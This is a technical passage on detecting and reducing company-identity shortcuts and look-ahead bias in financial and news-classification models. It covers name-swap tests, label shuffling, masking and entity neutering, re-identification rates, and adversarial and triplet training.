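D shows whether the new names raise or lower predictions overall, but increases and decreases can cancel out. In the experiment by Nakagawa and colleagues, when GPT-3.5-turbo had the company's name, it raised almost as many scores as it lowered. That gives a D of about −0.01, which looks like no effect, but an A of about 0.33. For models that choose a category, testers usually report the *flip rate*, the share of records whose category changes.

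Some of the change in the prediction may be noise. A tester can estimate the noise by running the original record again, or by replacing the name with another spelling of the same name. Only change beyond that amount is evidence that the model responds to the company.

In a variant of the test, Haroon and colleagues added the channel's name to a video's title. GPT-4o classified "The yule log Christmas tradition" as neutral from the title alone, but as conservative when the prompt named Fox News as the source. It changed its label for "Haberman says Trump has been diminished but isn't dead politically" from neutral to liberal when the prompt named CNN.

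On 1,000 political videos from news channels, giving GPT-4o the channel's name raised its accuracy from 54% to 70% for liberal videos and by 7 percentage points for conservative ones. The name changed its predictions less for political videos from other kinds of channel, probably because GPT-4o was unfamiliar with many of those channels.

The channel's name could have raised GPT-4o's accuracy without helping it interpret the videos. The labels came from a method that estimates a video's slant from the politics of the Twitter users who share it. If conservatives share most Fox News videos, even a video of a yule log may receive a conservative label, and the channel's name will predict that label well. A stricter test would attach CNN's name to the Fox titles and measure how often the predictions followed the name.

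Swapping one company for another can also change the right answer. News of falling oil prices is good for an airline and bad for an oil producer, so a competent model should change its prediction when one replaces the other. Choosing a similar company in the same industry reduces this problem. It also avoids implausible records, such as a bakery with offshore drilling rigs, which may change a model's prediction simply because they are unusual.

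Most name swaps don't change a model's output, so finding the ones that do takes many tests. In *Towards a More Efficient Bias Detection in Financial Language Models*, Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) looked for a way to find revealing swaps sooner. They changed terms for gender, race and physical characteristics, not company names, in 16,969 sentences from financial texts, which produced 125,161 pairs. Five models then classified each sentence as positive, negative or neutral.

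When the researchers changed one characteristic at a time, the flip rate was 4.0% for FinMA and 6.1% for FinGPT, two language models with seven billion parameters, and about 0.6% for three much smaller classifiers. Some flips may have been reasonable, since the word list also swapped "CEO" for "Assistant", and investors care more about a chief executive's resignation than an assistant's.

The researchers then used a small classifier, DistilRoBERTa, to choose which pairs to try first on the larger models. For each pair, they measured how far its probabilities for the three answers moved, even if its preferred answer stayed the same. If the probabilities were pᵢ before the swap and qᵢ after it, and mᵢ is the average of the two, the *Jensen–Shannon distance* is

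√(½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)).

The distance is 0 if the probabilities did not change and 1 if no answer has a nonzero probability in both sets. The 20% of pairs with the largest distances contained 73% of FinMA's flips, compared with about 20% for a random selection. For FinGPT, however, ranking pairs by distance found slightly fewer flips than a random order over the first 40% of pairs. A small model can therefore save a lot of effort, but testers first need to check that it reacts to the same records as the larger one.

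Testers can also miss a shortcut by changing one term at a time. When Hadj Kacem and colleagues changed two characteristics together, about 31% of the resulting flips in FinGPT's predictions had not appeared with either change alone. By analogy, a model might identify a company from either its name or its chief executive's name, so the prediction would change only when both were replaced. If the model identifies the company from its accounts, changing the name may have no effect.

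### Shuffling labels between entities

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, developed a test that detects recognition through any trace in the data. It applies when all of an entity's records have the same label. They used it on people, but the procedure is the same for companies:

1. Divide the records at random into a training set and a test set, so that the same entities appear in both.
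2. Shuffle the labels between entities. Give all of an entity's records its new label, in both sets.
3. Train a new model on the training records with their new labels.
4. Score it on the test records, using the new labels as the correct answers.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and compare the scores with the score of a model trained and tested on the real labels.

Suppose eight companies each have one record in the training set and one in the test set. Shuffling the labels among companies, with both of a company's records getting the same label, may leave a healthy company labelled "default" in both sets. Nothing in its accounts supports that label, but a model that recognises the company can repeat the label from training. A model that cannot recognise companies will be right about half the time on average.

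If the shuffled scores are near an AUC of 0.5, recognition contributes little, but if they are well above 0.5, recognition alone can produce a good score on a random split. The share of shuffled scores that equal or exceed the real score is a p-value, and a small value indicates that the model has learned something besides identity.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to three collections of data on Parkinson's disease, with 1,000 shuffles each. The shuffled scores were well above 0.5 in all three. The clearest case was a set of voice recordings from 22 people, half of them patients. The shuffled AUCs centred on 0.95, and the real AUC fell in the middle of them, so the model scored no better with the real diagnoses than with meaningless ones. With recordings of 22 people tapping on a phone screen, recognising individuals also raised the score, but the real AUC was higher than almost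 all the shuffled ones, which shows that the model had also learned something about the disease.

The shuffled scores fell as the number of people rose (from 22 to 42 to 240 for the voice recordings). The researchers say this is because more people are harder to tell apart. But the groups also differed in the number of recordings per person, with at least 100 in the smallest group and at least 10 in the largest. Fewer examples of each voice would also make recognition harder, so the comparison does not separate the two effects.

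The researchers found signs that models tested on held-out people had underfit, as Little had predicted in his objection. But models had also scored high with meaningless labels by recognizing people, so the researchers concluded that underfitting alone could not explain the gap between the two splits.

Zhou and colleagues had run a similar test on the news articles. After they shuffled the ratings between outlets, RoBERTa, given the title and article, still reached 95.0% on a random split, compared with 96.9% for the real ratings. Logistic regression fell from 77.5% to 66.3%. The researchers concluded that the models were memorising outlets instead of judging reliability. Their result shows that RoBERTa can memorise outlets, and that recognising them could account for nearly all of its random-split score. RoBERTa may also have learned something else from the real ratings, since it averaged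 80.4% on new outlets, where memorised ratings don't help.

The test also requires a single label for each company, which a company that repaid three loans and defaulted on the fourth does not have. Very small groups have too few possible label assignments to produce a low p-value. If two of four companies defaulted, there are only six ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot fall below about one in six.

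If a language model memorized a retailer's bankruptcy during its earlier training, that helps it predict the real label but not a shuffled one. Its score on the real labels will then stand out above its scores on shuffled labels, and the memorization will look like skill at reading accounts.

### Looking inside the model

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as which company a record belongs to, from the numbers a model computes internally. If it can identify the company for records it was not trained on, those numbers contain information about identity. The classifiers that identified medical centres from the embeddings of pathology models were probes. Asking a language model to name the company in a masked text gives similar evidence.

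Suppose a model reduces each loan record to two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and computes its prediction from the score

s = 2h₁ + 0h₂.

If h₂ has a different value for each company, a probe can identify every company from it. But the model multiplies h₂ by zero, so replacing one company's value with another's never changes the prediction. A real network can also contain information that doesn't affect its answers. To show that a model uses identity, a tester has to change the identity, or its link to the label, and see the predictions or the score change.

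*Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, a 2019 review, describes similar evidence for another misleading clue. Surgical markings on the skin led a model to give higher probabilities of melanoma.

*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* tested for an identity shortcut in data on children's movements. Classifiers trained to identify the participants were right every time, which showed that a shortcut was possible. The researchers then shuffled the diagnoses between children, keeping each child's records together. The scores showed that classifiers trained for the diagnostic task could use identity, and the researchers concluded that recognizing the children had contributed to the accuracy on random splits.

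An *attribution map* shows how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, like the heat maps that revealed the tag in the horse pictures. In a logistic regression, each word's weight already gives this information. Zhou and colleagues examined the weights of a model trained on titles from FakeNewsNet, a collection of stories from fact-checking websites. The words that counted most towards "unreliable" included "trump", "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". The model was about 78% accurate, only three points below a BERT model that also used the articles. The researchers attribute this to the fact-checkers' choice of stories, because most of the unreliable ones were celebrity gossip.

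Attribution maps work best when identity is concentrated in one visible place, such as a tag or a name. If a model recognises a company from its assets, inventories and debts, the map will highlight those three figures, but it would also highlight them if the model were assessing the company's finances properly. A highlighted name is ambiguous too, because the model may be using a memorised outcome or relevant background about the industry. Editing the highlighted part and rerunning the model directly tests whether that part affects the prediction.

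### Reading the results together

An entity-held-out split measures how well a model will do on new entities. The identity-only baseline shows how well any model could do on the same data using identity alone, and the label shuffle shows how well this type of model can do by recognizing entities when content cannot help. Finding out whether a name affects a particular prediction requires a swap test. Probes show whether a model contains identity information, while attribution maps suggest which part of the input to change in a swap test.

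| Results | Most likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| High on known entities, low on new ones, strong identity-only baseline | The model relies on an identity shortcut | Compare models trained with and without the test entities, using the same test records |
| High on known entities, low on new ones, weak identity-only baseline | The model has learned how each entity's features behave, the new entities are harder, or the baseline is a poor learner | Try another baseline and several held-out splits |
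| High on known and new entities, strong identity-only baseline | Identity predicts the label, but the model can also use content | Test records that contradict the entity's usual label |
| High on new entities, but predictions change when the name changes | A language model is using what it learned about the entity before this training | Test it on events after its knowledge cutoff, with and without names |
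| Low on new entities, but predictions do not change when the name changes | The model recognises entities from indirect traces, or new entities are harder | Shuffle labels between entities, with names removed |
| Shuffled scores well above chance, real score higher still | The model uses recognition and something else, which may be content or remembered outcomes | Test it on new entities and on events after the cutoff |
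| A probe identifies entities, but new-entity scores and swap tests show no problem | Identity is present in the model but has little effect on these predictions | Repeat the tests if the link between entities and labels changes |

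## Removing names from the input, and what is lost

If a model relies too heavily on company names, an analyst can replace names and other identifying terms with neutral placeholders before the model receives the text. This is called *masking*. It requires no retraining, so it works even with commercial models that only their developers can change. But the model may still infer the company from the remaining text (*re-identification*), and the removed words may have contained information it needed.

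### Four ways to hide a company

The table shows how four methods would change a short announcement by Norvale, a fictional retailer. The methods are ordered by how much they hide, from least to most.

| Method | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| No masking | Norvale said on 12 March 2024 that it will close 82 of its 410 stores, mostly in Ohio, and lay off 10,000 workers. Norvale's chief executive, Dana Cole, expects to save $300 million a year. |
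| Deleting the name | Said on 12 March 2024 that it will close 82 of its 410 stores, mostly in Ohio, and lay off 10,000 workers. Chief executive, Dana Cole, expects to save $300 million a year. |
| Consistent placeholder | FIRM_1 said on 12 March 2024 that it will close 82 of its 410 stores, mostly in Ohio, and lay off 10,000 workers. FIRM_1's chief executive, Dana Cole, expects to save $300 million a year. |
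| Entity recogniser | ORG_1 said on DATE_1 that it will close NUMBER_1 of its NUMBER_2 stores, mostly in PLACE_1, and lay off NUMBER_3 workers. ORG_1's chief executive, PERSON_1, expects to save MONEY_1 a year. |
| Entity neutering | A company plans to shut some of its outlets, mainly in one region, and to reduce its workforce. A senior leader expects lower yearly costs. |

Deleting Norvale's name leaves the chief executive, the date and the number of stores in the text, and each of these helps identify the company. The deletion can also make the text ambiguous. If Norvale were selling stores to a rival, a version without either name might not show whether the company being assessed was the buyer or the seller.

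A consistent placeholder solves that problem. The program gives each company its own label, so the rival would be FIRM_2 wherever it appeared. Glasserman and Lin used a cruder placeholder, "Blahblahblah", for both the company and its products.

An entity recogniser is a model that finds names, places, dates and amounts in a text. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) used one from the software library spaCy that distinguishes 18 types of term. It marked 19% of the text in transcripts of earnings calls, the conference calls in which managers discuss their results, and 38% of the text in news headlines. Masking these terms was indiscriminate, and replaced even the words "today" and "annual" in a 2024 Apple call.

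*Entity neutering* comes from Engelberg, Manela and colleagues (2025). One language model masks the text and a second tries to name the company. If the second succeeds, the first paraphrases the text to remove recognisable expressions, and this repeats until the second model fails. In Wu and colleagues' version, a text also fails the check if the model guesses the date of the call to within seven days, and the procedure stops after three rounds whatever the result. In the Apple transcript, the procedure changed "Please note" to "Please be aware" and the SEC to "the regulatory body".

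Engelberg and colleagues tested the method on more than 500,000 financial news articles. They report that after neutering, ChatGPT and other language models identified the company no more often than chance. Among articles whose company the models could not identify, the sentiment of the original and neutered text agreed more than 90% of the time, and both versions predicted share returns about equally well. They also applied the method to earnings calls and to the sections of annual reports where managers explain results.

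These results suggest that neutering keeps most of a text's general tone. But the 90% figure excludes articles that the procedure failed to disguise, and high agreement is easy to reach if most articles are plainly good or bad news. The figure also doesn't show what happens with an announcement like Norvale's, where the same layoffs might signal distress or careful management.

### Names in searches for similar texts

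Deleting names is often good enough when the task doesn't depend on who is involved. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) studies text embeddings, which programs compare to find documents with similar content. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge.

The researchers' opening example compares three stories. In the first, a man called Alejandro feeds an injured bird. The second describes the same events in different words, with a character called Jelani. In the third, Alejandro hunts the bird for food. Eighteen of 19 embedding models scored the first story as closer to the third than to the second. The shared name may be only part of the reason, because the third story also repeats more of the first one's wording.

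A larger test avoids that problem. The researchers made 20 versions of each of a set of film and book summaries, changing only the names of people and countries, and compared all 190 pairs. For the films, the average similarity ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 depending on the model, although the plots were the same. The 0.95 came from gte-base, which had given 0.97 to the two Alejandro stories with opposite meanings, so even that score is not necessarily a good result.

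This test did not cover company names, but they could cause the same problem. An analyst who searches for announcements similar to Norvale's, to find other retailers that closed a fifth of their stores, may mostly get other announcements by Norvale. Manchanda and Shivaswamy used language models to delete names before computing the embeddings, which improved the results on three practical tasks. They add in *What is in a name?* that deleting names is a poor choice when the task depends on knowing who is named.

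### Can a model still name the company?

A text can identify its subject without any names. *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023), an earlier study of re-identification, includes a masked passage that most readers would recognize as being about Abraham Lincoln, because it describes a man who was the sixteenth president of the United States, led the country through the Civil War and was assassinated in 1865.

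Company texts contain similar clues. Wu and colleagues used an entity recogniser to replace every name, place, date and number in earnings calls, but GPT-4o-mini could still identify the company from the rest of the conversation in 67% of the calls. After neutering, it could do so in 9%.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) tested newer language models on news about S&P 500 companies. These were *decision models*, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The masking replaced company names with "the company", people with "an executive" or "a person", and dates with words such as "recently". It also removed share prices and price movements, but kept earnings, revenue and the company's own forecasts, because those figures are the news.

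For each of 400 masked records from July to September 2025, a model had to pick the right company from four candidates. The three wrong candidates came from the same sector and size group as the right one. If the news was about a large bank, for example, all four candidates were large banks, so sector and size alone were not enough to find the answer.

The researchers also matched the distractors to the right company by amount of news. Otherwise a model could exploit the fact that the right company always has news, while a randomly chosen distractor may have none. Guessing from the amount of news alone was right 36% of the time with random distractors and 28% with matched ones. The researchers used 28% as the baseline instead of the 25% expected from blind guessing.

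The commercial models chose correctly in 62% to 74% of cases. If a model recognises a share k of the companies and guesses the rest at the baseline rate of 28%, its accuracy is k + 0.28(1 − k), so accuracies of 62% and 74% correspond to recognising about 47% and 64% of the companies. Laya, a model whose weights anyone can download, chose correctly in 32% of cases. With 400 records, the margin of error is about 4.5 points, so Laya may have done no better than the baseline.

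Several of the researchers have ties to finance firms. Two work for Zanista AI, which sells the news feed used in the study, a third works for TailState Intelligence, which prepared the data, and a fourth lists an affiliation with Increase Alpha. The team declares the links to Zanista and TailState as competing interests. The main conclusions do little to promote the news feed, since none of the preregistered trading strategies remained profitable after realistic costs. The bigger problem is that the 62% to 74% figures are hard to check, because the team published its code but not its data.

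### Recognition without recall

A model may recognise a drugmaker from a description of its best-known medicine without having learned how its shares moved on 14 August. Recognising the company makes look-ahead bias possible, but the bias also requires the model to recall what happened next.

Dehkordi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that recall produced the commercial models' results. First, these models' readings of the morning news were related to how far a share price moved between the previous close and the market's opening, but not to how it moved afterwards, and Laya showed the same pattern although it barely recognised the companies. Second, restoring the names hardly helped d1-ultra, the commercial model that recognised the most companies. Its *information coefficient*, the average daily rank correlation between its readings and the price movements, was 0.026 with masking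 and 0.029 without. Third, the commercial models, like other models, did worse in the first seven months of 2026 than in the last quarter of 2025, although a model that recalled the 2026 outcomes should have had an advantage.

The first reason is the most persuasive. A model that recognises most masked companies gains little from the names, so the second comparison would look much the same whether or not the model recalled the outcomes. The decline in 2026 could also occur if the models' training text contained less about recent months than about 2025. The researchers say that none of the three is a test of memorisation. All the models were released after the period under study, and the developers of the commercial ones have not disclosed their training data.

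In October 2026 the team registered a plan for a better test, which they have not yet run. It uses news published after the models' release, so the models cannot recall the outcomes. If recall helped the commercial models before, their information coefficients should fall more than those of simple baselines without such memory.

### Why neutering seems to hide companies better

The two teams gave their models different texts, which could explain why recognition was at chance in Engelberg and colleagues' study but 62% to 74% in Dehkordi and colleagues'. Engelberg and colleagues paraphrased each article until a model failed to recognise the company. Dehkordi and colleagues describe only replacements and deletions, and deliberately kept the company's financial figures. Under their rules, the announcement would still include the detail that a retailer is closing 82 of its 410 stores, whereas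 the neutered version omits the store count. Dehkordi and colleagues list store counts among the details that can point to a single company, much as figures in the accounts can.

How often a model identifies the company also depends on how it is asked. Wu and colleagues, following Engelberg and colleagues' procedure, had the model produce a name unaided, which is harder than choosing from four candidates. A model that could not have come up with "Norvale" might still pick it from a list if the store count in the text rules out the other three retailers, which have 90, 1,500 and 4,000 stores. A low rate of unaided naming may therefore overstate how well a text conceals its subject.

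Neutering also accepts a text once one particular model fails to recognise it, and a newer model trained on more text may still succeed. Engelberg and colleagues checked with several models, and Wu and colleagues' 9% for long transcripts is close enough to their result to suggest that the method is much stronger than placeholders. But the commercial models in Dehkordi and colleagues' test came out in October 2026, more than a year after *Entity Neutering*. Testing those models on neutered texts with the same four candidates would show how much of the apparent contradiction comes from the masking and how much from the models or the question.

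### Predicting downgrades with and without names

Stronger masking removes more of the content along with the names. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two companies that each announce 10,000 layoffs. The layoffs are another bad sign for a struggling retailer, but may be evidence of cost discipline at a profitable technology company. Masking reduces both announcements to the statement that FIRM_1 will lay off NUMBER_1 employees.

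To measure the damage, the researchers used earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024. GPT-4o-mini's training text ended in October 2023, so it should not have contained the outcomes. For each of 2,488 transcripts, they asked the model to score how likely S&P, the credit-rating agency, was to downgrade the company within twelve months. The model scored three versions of each transcript: the original text, the text masked with the entity recogniser, and the neutered text. The researchers then used a regression to relate each set of scores to the actual downgrades, comparing companies in the same industry and quarter and controlling for nine financial measures such as debt and profitability.

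They also repeated the masking but left one kind of term unmasked. The table shows how much the probability of a downgrade rises when the model's score is one standard deviation higher.

| Version of the transcript | Rise in downgrade probability |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 points |
| Neutered | 4.9 points |
| Entity recogniser, everything masked | 4.7 points |
| Same, but numbers and dates kept | 5.8 points |
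| Same, but people and organisations kept | 5.8 points |
| Same, but places kept | 4.9 points |
| Same, but other terms kept | 5.1 points |

Both kinds of masking weakened the link by about a fifth. This loss cannot have come from removing remembered outcomes, unless text from after October 2023 somehow reached the model.

Wu and colleagues express the relation between the scores as

A = ρR + u,

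where R is the score from the original text and A the score from the masked text, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between them is ρ, and u is the part of A that has nothing to do with R. If the original score already contains everything useful in the masked one, the link between A and downgrades should be ρ times as strong as the link between R and downgrades. The correlation was 0.91, which predicts a rise of about 5.5 points for the masked scores. The measured 4.7 and 4.9 are lower, but each has a standard error of about one point, so they fit the prediction.

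The framework also predicts that the masked score adds no information once the original score is known. When the researchers put both scores into the same regression, the original stayed a strong predictor, and neither kind of masked score made a statistically detectable contribution. They found the same with the reasoning model o3-mini. With the larger GPT-4o, the masked score made a small contribution of borderline significance.

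Neutering hid companies far better than the entity recogniser did, yet lost slightly less information, probably because it can replace a term with a description, such as "the regulatory body", while the recogniser leaves only a code. Replacing every name and number with a placeholder therefore seems a poor choice, because it loses a fifth of the signal and still leaves two-thirds of the companies recognisable.

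Keeping either numbers or the names of people and organisations recovered most of the loss. Both are much more common in the transcripts than places or other terms, so these versions also kept more of the original text. The experiment shows which categories are worth keeping, but not that a typical number is more informative than a typical place name.

The figures that carry information also help to identify a company. For Norvale, "about a fifth of its stores" would be a compromise, since it preserves the scale of the closures without the exact count. Dehkordi and colleagues did something similar when they converted background data on the market and the company's recent performance into words such as "moderate". They did not measure how much predictive information these words preserved.

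### Returns are less affected than downgrades

Masking did less damage when Wu and colleagues used the tone of earnings calls to explain how share prices reacted to them. When the tone score was one standard deviation higher, the return was 2.49 percentage points higher with the original text and 2.33 points higher with either masked version, about 6% less. For news headlines, the original and masked scores explained returns almost equally well once the regression controlled for other company data.

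That agrees with Engelberg and colleagues' finding that neutered news predicts returns about as well as the original. The market's reaction may depend mostly on whether managers reported good or bad results, which remains clear without names. A downgrade depends more on whether a company can carry its debts, so the amounts matter more. When both scores were used together, the original was also the stronger predictor of share-price volatility, investment spending, sales growth and growth in value added. The masked score still helped predict three of these four outcomes.

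The masked tone scores also added something to the original ones in the regressions on returns, which suggests that masking does more than lose information. One explanation is that masking would remove some of the distraction effect that Glasserman and Lin described, along with some of the useful context.

### Lost evidence and changed readings

Wu and colleagues then examined how masking changed the model's assessments. S&P publishes ten factors it considers when rating a company, such as competitive position, liquidity and the risks of the countries where it operates. For each transcript and factor, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini for a risk score and an exact quotation to support it. They compared the quotations from the original and masked texts.

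Masking can do harm in two ways. In *evidence displacement*, the model no longer finds a passage it had used, or it cites a different one. Suppose the original Norvale call includes a statement that most of the closures are in Ohio, where a rival has opened 50 stores. If masking obscures the connection between the two companies, the model may cite a vague remark about "a challenging market" instead. In *interpretive distortion*, the model cites the same passage but scores it differently, for example because the masked text no longer shows whether savings of MONEY_1 are large or trivial.

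The total number of supported scores fell by only about 4%, but much of the supporting evidence changed. For competitive position, the model cited the same passage in only 34% of cases after the entity recogniser and 30% after neutering. Evidence about country risk fell by 46% and 40% respectively, as one might expect when place names are removed.

Masking with the entity recogniser also raised the model's average risk scores for cash flow, capital structure, financial policy and liquidity by three to four percentage points. The rises evidently differed between companies, which matters because an equal rise would have left the companies' ranking, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. For passages that the model cited in both versions, scores from the original text predicted downgrades, and scores from the masked text added no further predictive power.

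The researchers built intermediate scores to divide the loss between the two causes. One used the replacement passages but kept the original reading of the shared passages, and another kept the original passages but used the masked reading of the shared ones. They then measured how much of the variation in downgrades each set of scores explained. The apparent effect of each cause depends on which change is made first, so they averaged the results from both orders, a method called Shapley decomposition.

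For example, suppose the original scores explain 10% of the variation. Replacing the passages alone lowers this to 9.4%, rereading alone lowers it to 9.0%, and doing both lowers it to 8.5%. Replacement therefore lowers the figure by 0.6 points if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, an average of 0.55. Rereading lowers it by 1.0 points if it comes first and 0.9 if it comes second, an average of 0.95. The two averages add up to the total loss of 1.5 points.

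In the real data, displaced evidence accounted for 41% of the loss and changed readings for 59% under both kinds of masking. These shares depend on the model's quotations, and the passage a model quotes to support a score may not be what produced the score. Because the comparison relied on similar wording, paraphrasing may also have caused some unchanged evidence to be counted as displaced. The more general conclusion that the same sentence can be less useful without its context does not depend on the exact split.

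### A warning sign for individual documents

Masking harms some texts much more than others. Wu and colleagues propose the *anonymization gap* as a way to find them:

gap = |A/ρ − R|.

Suppose ρ is 0.9 and a transcript's original score is 1.0, one standard deviation above the average. The general weakening would lower that score to 0.9, so a masked score of 0.9 gives a gap of 0. If the masked score is 0, masking has erased the warning and the gap is 1.

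The masked score should be less reliable where the gap is large. Let β be the strength of the link between R and the outcome, and write A = ρ(R + v), so that the gap is the size of v. If v is equally likely to be positive or negative and is unrelated to R, then among documents with gap g, the covariance between A and the outcome is ρβ, and the variance of A is ρ²(1 + g²). The strength of the link is the first divided by the second:

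b(g) = β / [ρ(1 + g²)].

At a gap of 1, the masked score is half as informative as at a gap of 0. In the downgrade data, the link between the masked score and downgrades was also weaker when the gap was larger, by 37% for the entity recogniser and 24% for neutering per standard deviation of the gap. The link also weakened with a larger gap when only calls after the knowledge cutoff were counted.

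An analyst can compute the gap between the original and masked scores for any collection of documents, without knowing what later happened to the companies. But the gap measures only how much the scores differ, not which one is wrong. If a document predates the model's training cutoff, the original score may partly reflect the model's memory of what happened to the company. If masking removes that memory, the gap will be large because the masking worked.

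### Does the difference measure look-ahead bias?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the difference between results with original and masked text. Engelberg and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. Wu and colleagues reply that some of it may come from information lost in masking, since they found a difference even after the training cutoff, where there should be no look-ahead bias.

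The two positions are less opposed than they sound. Let L be the improvement that recalled outcomes bring with the original text, and L′ the part of it that survives masking because the model still recognises the company. Let I be the information lost through masking, and D the harm from distraction that masking removes. Then

difference = (L − L′) + I − D.

If masking hides every company and there is no distraction, the difference is L + I, which is a valid but loose upper bound on L. In the downgrade test, the bound would be 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when the true bias should be zero. An analyst would be wrong to treat the whole difference as bias and conclude that masking has corrected the forecast.

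More generally, the difference is an upper bound only if I is at least L′ + D. This condition can fail when a model still recognises many companies, as with the placeholders, or when distraction is strong. In Glasserman and Lin's trading test, for example, the difference was negative before the cutoff, so it could not be an upper bound on a bias that they assume can only raise returns.

Wu and colleagues also looked for look-ahead bias directly, by adding calls from November 2022 to October 2023 and estimating

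downgrade = d₀ + d₁·S + d₂·P + d₃·(S × P) + error,

where S is the model's score and P is 1 for calls before the cutoff and 0 for later ones. If the model recalled downgrades, its scores should predict them better before the cutoff, and d₃ should be positive. It was slightly negative and close to zero for the original text and both masked versions. For many of the earlier calls, part of the following twelve months fell after the cutoff, so the model could not have recalled every outcome. The researchers therefore repeated the test with downgrades within three months and again found no positive effect.

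This result is imprecise. For the original text, d₃ was −0.5 points with a standard error of about 1.6, so the data are compatible with a look-ahead effect of up to nearly 3 points, almost half of the 6.1-point link after the cutoff.

The test also assumes that, without look-ahead bias, the model's scores would predict downgrades equally well in both periods. If downgrades were harder to predict in the earlier period, recall could have offset the difference and left d₃ near zero. For share returns, d₃ was significantly negative, which should not happen whether or not the model recalls anything. Wu and colleagues conclude that the assumption probably failed in that case, so they make no claim about look-ahead bias in the return forecasts. They rely on the test for downgrades because the result there was not anomalous, but this does not prove that the assumption holds.

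The downgrade result also does not carry over to other tasks. Gao and colleagues found signs of recall in forecasts of returns and investment spending. *Discussion* (2026), a set of slides about their paper, points out that the forecasts could still predict outcomes after the cutoff, when the effect linked to recall had disappeared. It recommends separating this accuracy from accuracy due to recall. Recall may have mattered less in Wu and colleagues' data because a rating change at a medium-sized manufacturer probably leaves fewer traces in the training text than a jump in a famous company's share price.

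An analyst can avoid much of this uncertainty by comparing original and masked text only on documents from after the model's cutoff, but these samples cover short periods. Wu and colleagues had 14 months of calls, and they would have had fewer months if they had used a model with a later cutoff.

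## Changing the model instead of the input

A developer who controls a model can train it not to rely on identity, remove identity from the numbers it computes, or correct its answers as it produces them. These methods can also deal with indirect traces of identity that masking would miss, such as an outlet's house style.

### Outlets recognised without their names

Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, trained models to predict whether a news article leans left, centre or right. They collected 34,737 articles by 73 outlets from AllSides, which rates individual articles as well as outlets, and removed the names of authors and outlets. BERT, when trained to identify the outlet, still named the right one for 80.1% of the articles, compared with 10.2% for always guessing the most common outlet.

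To measure how much this mattered, the researchers tested every model on the same 1,200 articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets. One training set included other articles from those outlets, and the second included none, as in an entity-held-out split. The table shows accuracy for BERT and an LSTM, an older and much smaller type of network.

| Model | Test outlets seen in training | Test outlets not seen |
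|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 66.2% | 32.3% |
| BERT | 79.8% | 36.8% |

Always guessing the most common leaning would have scored 41.7%. The test articles were the same, so the 43-point gap cannot come from harder articles. The training set with the familiar outlets was somewhat larger (26,828 articles against 22,969), but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

Only 1,080 articles, or 3.1%, had a different leaning from their outlet. A model that recognises the outlet and predicts its usual leaning would therefore be right 96.9% of the time on familiar outlets. Training does little to replace that rule with one based on the article's politics, because the rule produces errors only on the exceptions.

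### Training against an outlet classifier

The first remedy that Baly and colleagues tried was *adversarial training*. An encoder turns each article into a vector. One classifier predicts the leaning from the vector, and a second predicts the outlet. The encoder's training minimises

label loss − λ × outlet loss,

so the encoder improves its score by helping the first classifier and hindering the second. The outlet classifier meanwhile trains to reduce its own loss. In practice, a step called gradient reversal flips the sign of the outlet classifier's training signal before it reaches the encoder. The researchers tried values of λ from 0 to 1 and chose 0.7 using articles from 15 other outlets, so they did not tune it on the test outlets.

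To see what the objective rewards, consider a simplified case with 72 equally common outlets, 24 of each leaning, and no exceptions. The log loss of a guess among n equally likely answers is ln n.

| What the vector contains | Label loss | Outlet loss | Objective at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 1.10 | 4.28 | −1.90 |
| The leaning only | 0 | 3.18 | −2.22 |
| The outlet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

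Lower values are better, so the best vector contains the leaning and nothing else about the outlet. The first two rows tie at λ = 1. When λ is higher, discarding the leaning too gives a lower value, because the leaning alone narrows the choice of outlet from 72 to 24.

Even with the right λ, the encoder can recognise the outlet internally, look up its usual leaning and put only that leaning in the vector. Such an encoder scores −2.22, the same as one that judges the article's politics, but it fails on a new outlet. Only articles that depart from their outlet's usual leaning can distinguish the two encoders, and these made up 3.1% of the real data.

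Adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy on unseen outlets from 36.8% to 46.2%. The LSTM's accuracy rose from 32.3% to 40.6%, still lower than always guessing the same class would achieve. Baly and colleagues did not report whether a newly trained classifier could still identify the outlet from the vectors. That check matters because later research found that adversarial methods had failed to remove the information they targeted, as *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) notes.

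### Triplets built from the exceptions

The second remedy uses the exceptions directly. Each training example is a *triplet* of articles on the same topic: an anchor, a positive example with the same leaning from a different outlet, and a negative example with a different leaning from the same outlet. The loss is

max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0),

where D is the distance between two articles' vectors and ε is a margin. Suppose the anchor starts at distance 5 from the positive example and 2 from the negative one, because the encoder groups articles by house style. With a margin of 1, the loss is 4. It reaches zero once the positive example is closer than the negative one by at least the margin.

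An encoder that looks up the outlet's usual leaning cannot do this, because it would give the anchor and the negative example, which come from the same outlet, the same vector. The two articles have different leanings, so at least one must be an exception to the outlet's usual leaning. The researchers sampled 35,017 triplets from a data set with 1,080 exceptions, so they used each exception at least 32 times on average. This makes up for the rarity of exceptions in ordinary training, but it also makes the method depend on a few articles and on AllSides having rated them correctly.

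After this stage, the researchers trained the encoder on the leanings in the usual way. BERT reached 51.4% on unseen outlets and the LSTM 46.4%.

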